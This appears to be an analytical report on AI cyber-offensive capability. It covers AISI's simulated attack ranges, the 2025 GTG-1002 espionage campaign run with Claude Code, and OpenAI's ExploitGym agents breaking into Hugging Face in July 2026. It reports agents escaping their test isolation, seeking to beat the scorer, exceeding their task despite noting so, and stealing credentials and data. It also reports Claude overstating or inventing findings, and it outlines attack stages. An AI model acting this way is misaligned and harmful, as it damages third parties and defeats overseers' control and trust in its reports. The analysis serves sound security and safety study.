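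They tested for levelling off by comparing each model's average at 50 million tokens with its average at 100 million, and counted even a very small rise as continued progress. With five or ten attempts at a 32-step attack, one extra step in a single attempt would have been enough. The newer Mythos Preview levelled off by this test, so it completed no further steps in the second half of its budget. Its unfinished attempts were stuck, and a modest increase in the budget might not have let them finish.

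This also suggests that its completed attempts used 30 million to 50 million tokens. The models received feedback only on whether they had finished, not on partial progress. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and say that other software or another way of dividing the budget could produce larger gains. A stuck model might benefit from a structured record of what it has found, or from a second agent that tries another route, but AISI didn't test either in this study.

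### The cost of a completed attack

An attempt that uses all 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI. An attempt of the same length costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI does not report that any of these four models completed the attack.

AISI gives no price for Mythos Preview on this network, but ExploitBench allows a rough estimate. An average attempt there by Mythos Preview cost about seven times as much as one by Opus 4.7. If the same ratio applied here, an attempt that used the whole budget would cost about $600. Dividing by each version's success rate gives $2,000 per completed attack for the April version and $1,000 for the newer one. The real figures could be lower because successful attempts stop before using all their tokens.

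Hacktron valued about 20 hours of its researcher's time at $4,000. At that rate, a human expert who finished The Last Ones in AISI's estimated time would cost two to four times as much as Mythos Preview. The saving is uncertain because the true success rates are uncertain. At a true rate of 7%, the lowest compatible with the April result, each completed attack by the model would cost about $8,600.

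The comparison also assumes that failed attempts cost only tokens, which would not hold on a guarded network.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It is no easier than The Last Ones, despite having fewer steps. In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times but could not finish Cooling Tower, and soon afterwards GPT-5.5 failed to finish it too.

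Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so it had little chance to show whether it could attack the industrial equipment behind them. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks.

In May, the newer checkpoint became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, including the industrial part, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI does not say where the other seven failed, so it is unclear whether the office systems were still the main obstacle. As with the three completions of The Last Ones, the true success rate could be from 7% to 65%.

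### Zero Energy, a better-defended network

AISI planted weaknesses in both early ranges for the attacker to find. A model might therefore do well on them by recognising familiar mistakes and still fail on a network whose designers tried to remove such mistakes. AISI also built a harder range, Zero Energy, without planting an attack route. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network's research section.

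The range simulates a company with sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range has separate Windows account systems for the corporate, management and research sections, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The range also encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models had to recover a stored form of the research administrator's password.

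GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These samples are still small, but they rule out low success rates much more firmly than the earlier ones. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 74% or more, and 11 in 11 with 72% or more.

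A typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

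Besides applying known exploits, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. AISI had switched off internet access, so the models could not look up the techniques during the attack.

However, a fault in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first taking over the machines exposed to the outside, though they still had no login details. The Last Ones also gives the attacker access at the start, so neither test shows that a model could have broken in from the internet. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

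AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network had no cloud services or real users. Help Net Security points out that most organisations' networks differ considerably from this one. Some differences would help an attacker, since years of forgotten accounts and old software create openings that a small new network lacks.

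### Tests with active defenders

In April, AISI said it would test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy only partly meets this description, because its endpoint protection runs automatically but no person or AI agent investigates alarms or shuts the attacker out. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no results from a range with active defenders.

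AISI's ranges have no defenders, who could make a large difference to an attack that usually lasts 15 hours. In one of the trials by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI defender detected an attacker after 32 minutes. A security team that responded that quickly would have many hours to disconnect machines or change passwords. But a model might behave differently if it had to avoid detection, which AISI's ranges don't require.

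In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh similarly says the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, whose alarms may also go unmonitored.

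## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding software, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. These were real organisations, unlike the undefended simulated networks in the AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

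Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, mainly from its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* gives the number as four. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

### The campaign phase by phase

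The operators built a framework that sent Claude one task after another, and they stepped in at certain points to review the results. The table combines Anthropic's report with comments from Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
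|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose each target and entered it into the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Listed the target's systems, services and login methods, working on several targets at once | Reviewed the findings before Claude went further |
| Finding and testing a vulnerability | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit, checked that it worked and wrote a report | Approved the use of the exploit to break in |
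| Harvesting credentials | Collected passwords, keys and certificates from the target's systems | Reviewed them and authorised their use |
| Lateral movement | Worked out which systems each credential opened and mapped the internal network | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service | Decided what to take and keep |

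Claude also kept written records throughout, which let the operators resume an attack after a break. Anthropic found signs that the operators later handed their access to other teams.

Claude did a lot of work before each approval. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and confirmed that its exploit succeeded before an operator's review, which took two to ten minutes. In an example of a database theft, it worked for two to six hours, during which it created a hidden account that would let the attackers return. Anthropic lists no separate approval for creating the account.

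*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes one intrusion in more detail. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it relay commands into the victim's internal cloud network. There it collected login keys and used them to move between systems. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and an operator directed the final download.

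The campaign was an attack path rather than an exploit chain. Guru and colleagues describe only one software flaw, and the attack otherwise relied on stolen credentials, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did when moving between hosts in simulated networks.

### How Anthropic reached 80% to 90%

Anthropic says it based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not say what it counted as a unit of work. It applies the share to "tactical operations" in its full report and to the whole campaign in its shorter summary. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the share referred to the human tasks an effective attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

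The operators' share of the work depends on how it is measured. Claude would account for nearly all the work if requests were counted, since it made thousands of them at the campaign's peak. The operators' share would be much larger if decisions were counted, since Anthropic estimates that they made four to six critical decisions in each attack. Their share of the time in Anthropic's two examples is between 1% and 14%, which only partly overlaps with the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them.

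The estimate probably leaves out the work of building the framework, because little of that work would show up in the operators' use of Claude. Klein called building it the hardest part of the system and said it took intensive human work. The estimate therefore describes how the operation ran once the framework existed, and is a poor measure of how much expertise the group needed.

Anthropic also argues that the operation's speed, often several requests per second, proves that the model was acting autonomously. (The company first published the figure as thousands per second and corrected it a day later.) A person could not have typed each request that quickly, but an ordinary scanning program can work just as fast without making any decisions, so speed alone cannot show whether the model or the framework chose the next step.

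### Who joined the steps together

Anthropic describes the division of labour in two ways. In one passage, Claude breaks a complex attack into small technical tasks and gives them to other copies of itself. In another, Claude is an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic tracks the attack, moves it from phase to phase and combines the results of separate sessions.

Both descriptions could be accurate if they apply to different parts of the attack. The order of the phases was largely fixed in advance, and the framework and its operators controlled the move from one to the next. Within a phase, Claude seems to have made many of the connections itself. For example, it worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems. A fixed script would have struggled to adapt to unexpected parts of a victim's cloud network, as Guru and colleagues report Claude did.

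GTG-1002's framework did some of the same jobs as Incalmo, such as storing what the attacker had learned, but it left more of the work to the model. Incalmo's task agents chose and ran the exploits, whereas GTG-1002's framework connected Claude to common open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and Claude had to operate them and interpret their output.

Guru and colleagues consider this set-up the main difference between GTG-1002 and other attackers. The group used 30 of the techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as each of dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic has not published a comparison with the same model working alone, so it is unclear how much the chaining depended on the framework.

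The group's working hours suggest that the framework also depended on people. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He cited this as evidence of who they were. If the framework could have carried an attack through several phases unattended, the operators would have had reason to leave it running overnight. Their hours would fit better with a system that ran for a few hours and then needed approval to continue.

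### False reports of success

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. In Anthropic's examples, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The company calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but does not say how often it happened.

Even a low error rate can make an agent's reports unreliable when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent tries stolen passwords on 100 systems and they work on five. If it reports those five correctly but also claims success on 5% of the other 95, it will make about five false reports, so roughly half of its claimed successes will be wrong.

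These errors compound over a long attack, and an attacker who does not check for them may spend hours on a route that does not exist. Repeated login attempts with bad credentials can also alert the victim.

A program can easily check some of Claude's claims. The framework tested exploits by checking whether the target sent a signal back to the attackers, so the result did not depend on Claude's own account. A program can also test a password by logging in again. It is much harder to automate judgments about whether a stolen document is valuable or already public.

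The operators' reviews could therefore stop a false finding from reaching the next phase, as well as authorise risky steps. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all of Claude's results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes after hours of work. Perhaps the automatic tests caught most of the errors, or the operators missed many. Anthropic does not say whether false reports contributed to the failures against most of the 30 targets.

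### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that help defenders recognise an attacker. Without these, other organisations cannot tell whether the same group attacked them too, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information.

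Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations, but it left the public with no indicators to check. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report does include indicators for several other campaigns, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

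Indicators of compromise could confirm that someone broke into a network, but they would not settle the argument about autonomy because they don't show how much of the work Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for more relevant evidence, including the prompts, the failures and how often people had to intervene. She also wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well.

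Official sources have not independently confirmed Anthropic's account. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, follows it closely. Congress held a hearing on the subject, but used Anthropic's report as its starting point. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes the operation more cautiously than Anthropic does, calling it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

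Other critics doubted that the campaign mattered much. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences can detect. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary, but its claim is about who operated them. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better.

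Four successes out of 30 is about 13%, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a human team attacking the same targets. Anthropic also shut the campaign down, so some attacks may have been unfinished. A low success rate is easier to accept if each attempt takes little labour, and Klein estimates that the work would otherwise have required a team of about ten people.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get such reliable work from models that frustrate everyone else. The claim is more plausible than he allows, because good software made up for unreliable models in the Incalmo results. Anthropic's account also describes a model that often got things wrong and people who checked its work.

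Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that he told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating the senator. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it does not show that the account is false. LeCun also worked for a competitor.

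The two sides may disagree less about the facts than the headlines suggest. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic's evidence makes it likely that Claude carried out most of the individual actions, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude could have run the campaign without its operators.

### The judgement on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and judged that the model could not conduct mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. Anthropic does not name the model that GTG-1002 used, but it was probably an older one, because the company detected the campaign about two weeks before releasing Sonnet 4.5.

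An older model carried out most of the tactical work in a real espionage campaign, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, fell short of mostly autonomous attacks in tests. These results are compatible because the tests were more demanding. Sonnet 4.5 had to manage each simulated attack alone, whereas GTG-1002's operators gave Claude a framework, chose the targets and reviewed its findings. The operators could also abandon a well-defended target and try another, so they did not need a model capable of advanced attacks.

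The campaign casts doubt on the reassurance Anthropic took from the tests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the company said the gap in the model's abilities significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. That would follow if attackers had to rely on the model alone, but a model that can do each stage under supervision may be enough for an attacker with a good framework and a few skilled people.

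### How far the method has spread

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, including criminals and lone individuals, now works the way GTG-1002 did. Anyone can download frameworks that do much of the same job, which lowers the barrier that Klein had considered the highest. In one operation, criminals broke into a software provider and then took login tokens belonging to more than 40 other organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. In most of the operations it describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

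Anthropic selected these cases because they were unusual, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Guru and colleagues examined a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 of them (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking in, while 69% had used it to prepare for attacks by developing malware and other tools.

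## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with stolen credentials and moved through several parts of the company's network over a weekend. Nobody chose the target or approved the steps, whereas operators had done both in the 2025 espionage campaign.

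Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the records, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

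### How a test led to an attack

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark without the filters that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached the internet through flaws in a service that their test environment allowed them to use.

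The intrusion seems to have started with impossible tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to get credit.

Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The company concluded that they came to steal the test solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Most agents therefore had both motives, and the accounts differ on which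 mattered more.

The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test expected, and Wijk and colleagues say the agents could have scored full marks by submitting them. The agents did not submit them because they wrongly expected a second check on how they had obtained the answers.

In the records that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, in July, that the models may not have considered the work cheating.

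### The intrusion stage by stage

The table follows OpenAI's account. A cluster is a group of machines that a company manages together.

| Stage | What the agents did | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files and, later, run commands | User credentials exposed online, and new flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets |
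| Greater privileges | Went from a confined data-processing program to root on a production machine | Access to the cluster's own management functions |
| Credentials | Collected keys for cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and the company's private network | Secrets within reach of the captured programs |
| Lateral movement | Entered connected clusters and the private network | Stolen credentials |
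| Data | Copied four private code repositories, private benchmark files and rows from private datasets | Stolen credentials, and an access token forged with stolen key material |

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. (Wijk and colleagues mention only two.) Early the next morning, the same agent used a malicious dataset to make a server return its internal files, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Eleven and a half hours later, another agent got a data-processing server, or "worker", to run its commands. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers. OpenAI says they went from the first worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

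The agents therefore relied on new bugs mainly at the start. Once inside, they advanced mostly by using credentials and permissions, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did on simulated company networks.

Hugging Face's first disclosure described both entry flaws as ways to run code. OpenAI says the first flaw leaked files, and the security firm Elastic reports that Hugging Face's later timeline says the same. With that correction, the attack looks more like the browser and kernel chains that begin with a leak. But OpenAI doesn't say that the second flaw required anything the first had revealed, so they may have been two separate ways in. A third flaw exposed a small piece of a server's memory, but OpenAI doesn't connect it to any later stage.

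It is also unclear how much control the agents gained over one cluster. OpenAI describes their access there as both "administrator-equivalent" and "read-only", but read-only access would not let them change anything. In other connected clusters, they did make changes by starting new programs with high privileges.

### What many agents added

Agents that share their results are more likely to complete an attack than agents working alone, because any one of them can solve a stage for the whole group. Suppose an attack has five stages and each agent has a 20% chance of solving each stage. A single agent would complete the attack about once in 3,000 attempts. With 20 agents, the chance that at least one completes it would be 0.6% if they worked separately and 94% if they shared every solution.

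The 94% figure is too high if copies of the same model share blind spots, as they probably do. The calculation also assumes that once one agent finds a solution, it works for all of them. That was often true here, because a stolen credential works for anyone who holds it and agents could copy one another's methods. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the command-running technique on a different worker. Another took a credential from the message board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset, without having to break in.

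The message board also preserved progress after an agent's run ended, so a new agent could start from what others had found. This was not possible in the AI Security Institute's separate attempts. The agent that set up the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of others, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

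News of a breakthrough spread quickly. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Some agents specialised in one part of it, while others coordinated.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run. Their main examples come from the attempts to defeat the scorer, in which some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. The evidence is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to one instance of the research model, while Wijk and colleagues trace the file leak and the first command to different agents. If OpenAI is right, one agent might have carried out most of the attack alone, and the others mainly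 made it broader and faster. Giving one agent the same total budget, without a message board, would help settle whether the group was necessary.

The agents' cooperation also wasted effort. On 10 July, many agents spent the day requesting access to private datasets, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots. Others searched the company's network for a connection to their own test systems and found none. The main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one took a risky step after allowing only about 40 seconds for objections. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

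The pace was also uneven. Of the about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that Hugging Face reconstructed, 44% took place on 11 July, according to figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

### How the attack ended

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had already slowed by then, because a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. These included all 11 agents that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was.

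The remaining agents continued the attack after losing the coordinators. Late on 12 July, they connected to Hugging Face's private network with a key that an agent had taken on the evening of 11 July, before the mass shutdown. About two hours later, they downloaded Hugging Face's source code. Removing the most active attackers may therefore do little for a defender if the stolen keys remain valid.

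Hugging Face then tried to analyse the records of the intrusion with commercial AI models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

OpenAI took a week longer to realise that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, which helped connect the two investigations.

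Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or applications, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. The agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged the change. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that captured a worker tried to read more of the cluster's secrets, but the system blocked the attempt.

On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. OpenAI later reported that the agents had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and copied some private dataset rows into a public dataset.

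Defences and one agent's restraint both limited the damage. The agent had a key that could have shut down or deleted running machines at Hugging Face. An attacker who wanted to cause damage would have used it, but the agent's reasoning shows that it held back because of the ethical risks.

The agents broke into Hugging Face and copied files, so OpenAI's statement that they "successfully completed" their objectives is true of those two steps. But by 13 July they had not found a general way to beat the scorer, which Wijk and colleagues consider the agents' main goal.

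### Weak isolation or greater skill

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing an internal service, and they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of that service. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes this failure its main conclusion.

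SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written before the August reports, also plays down the agents' skill. It argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but used familiar techniques, and that the agents relied mostly on exposed credentials after they got in. The software developer Simon Willison disagrees and calls the attack "very sophisticated" (Willison, 2026), and OpenAI says it marks a critical shift in what attackers can do.

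Weak isolation explains how the agents reached the internet and why nobody at OpenAI stopped them for so long, but not how they broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Anyone else running the same agents with an internet connection would have faced the same defences.

The agents' skill is clearest at the entry stage. They found a new flaw in Hugging Face's systems within about 19 hours of obtaining working credentials, and a way to run commands later the same day. They had also found several previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's network. The later stages are less technically impressive. A program that only processed datasets gave the agents a way to get root access and keys for much of the company, although OpenAI describes the systems they attacked as "hardened". Stricter limits on that program might have confined the attack to a few servers.

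OpenAI paid for hundreds of agents to run for days, some of which could reason at greater length than its public products allow. A criminal group would need similar money and a model without the usual filters. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a model was more than 100 times as likely to attack outside infrastructure in the research set-up as it was with the company's production software and instructions. This is useful evidence about accidents but little evidence about deliberate misuse, because an attacker would write instructions that encourage the attack.

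The two explanations also overlap, since isolation that holds against one model can fail against a more capable one. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes break through a barrier, so it plans to add several independent barriers and monitor more closely what agents write as they reason.
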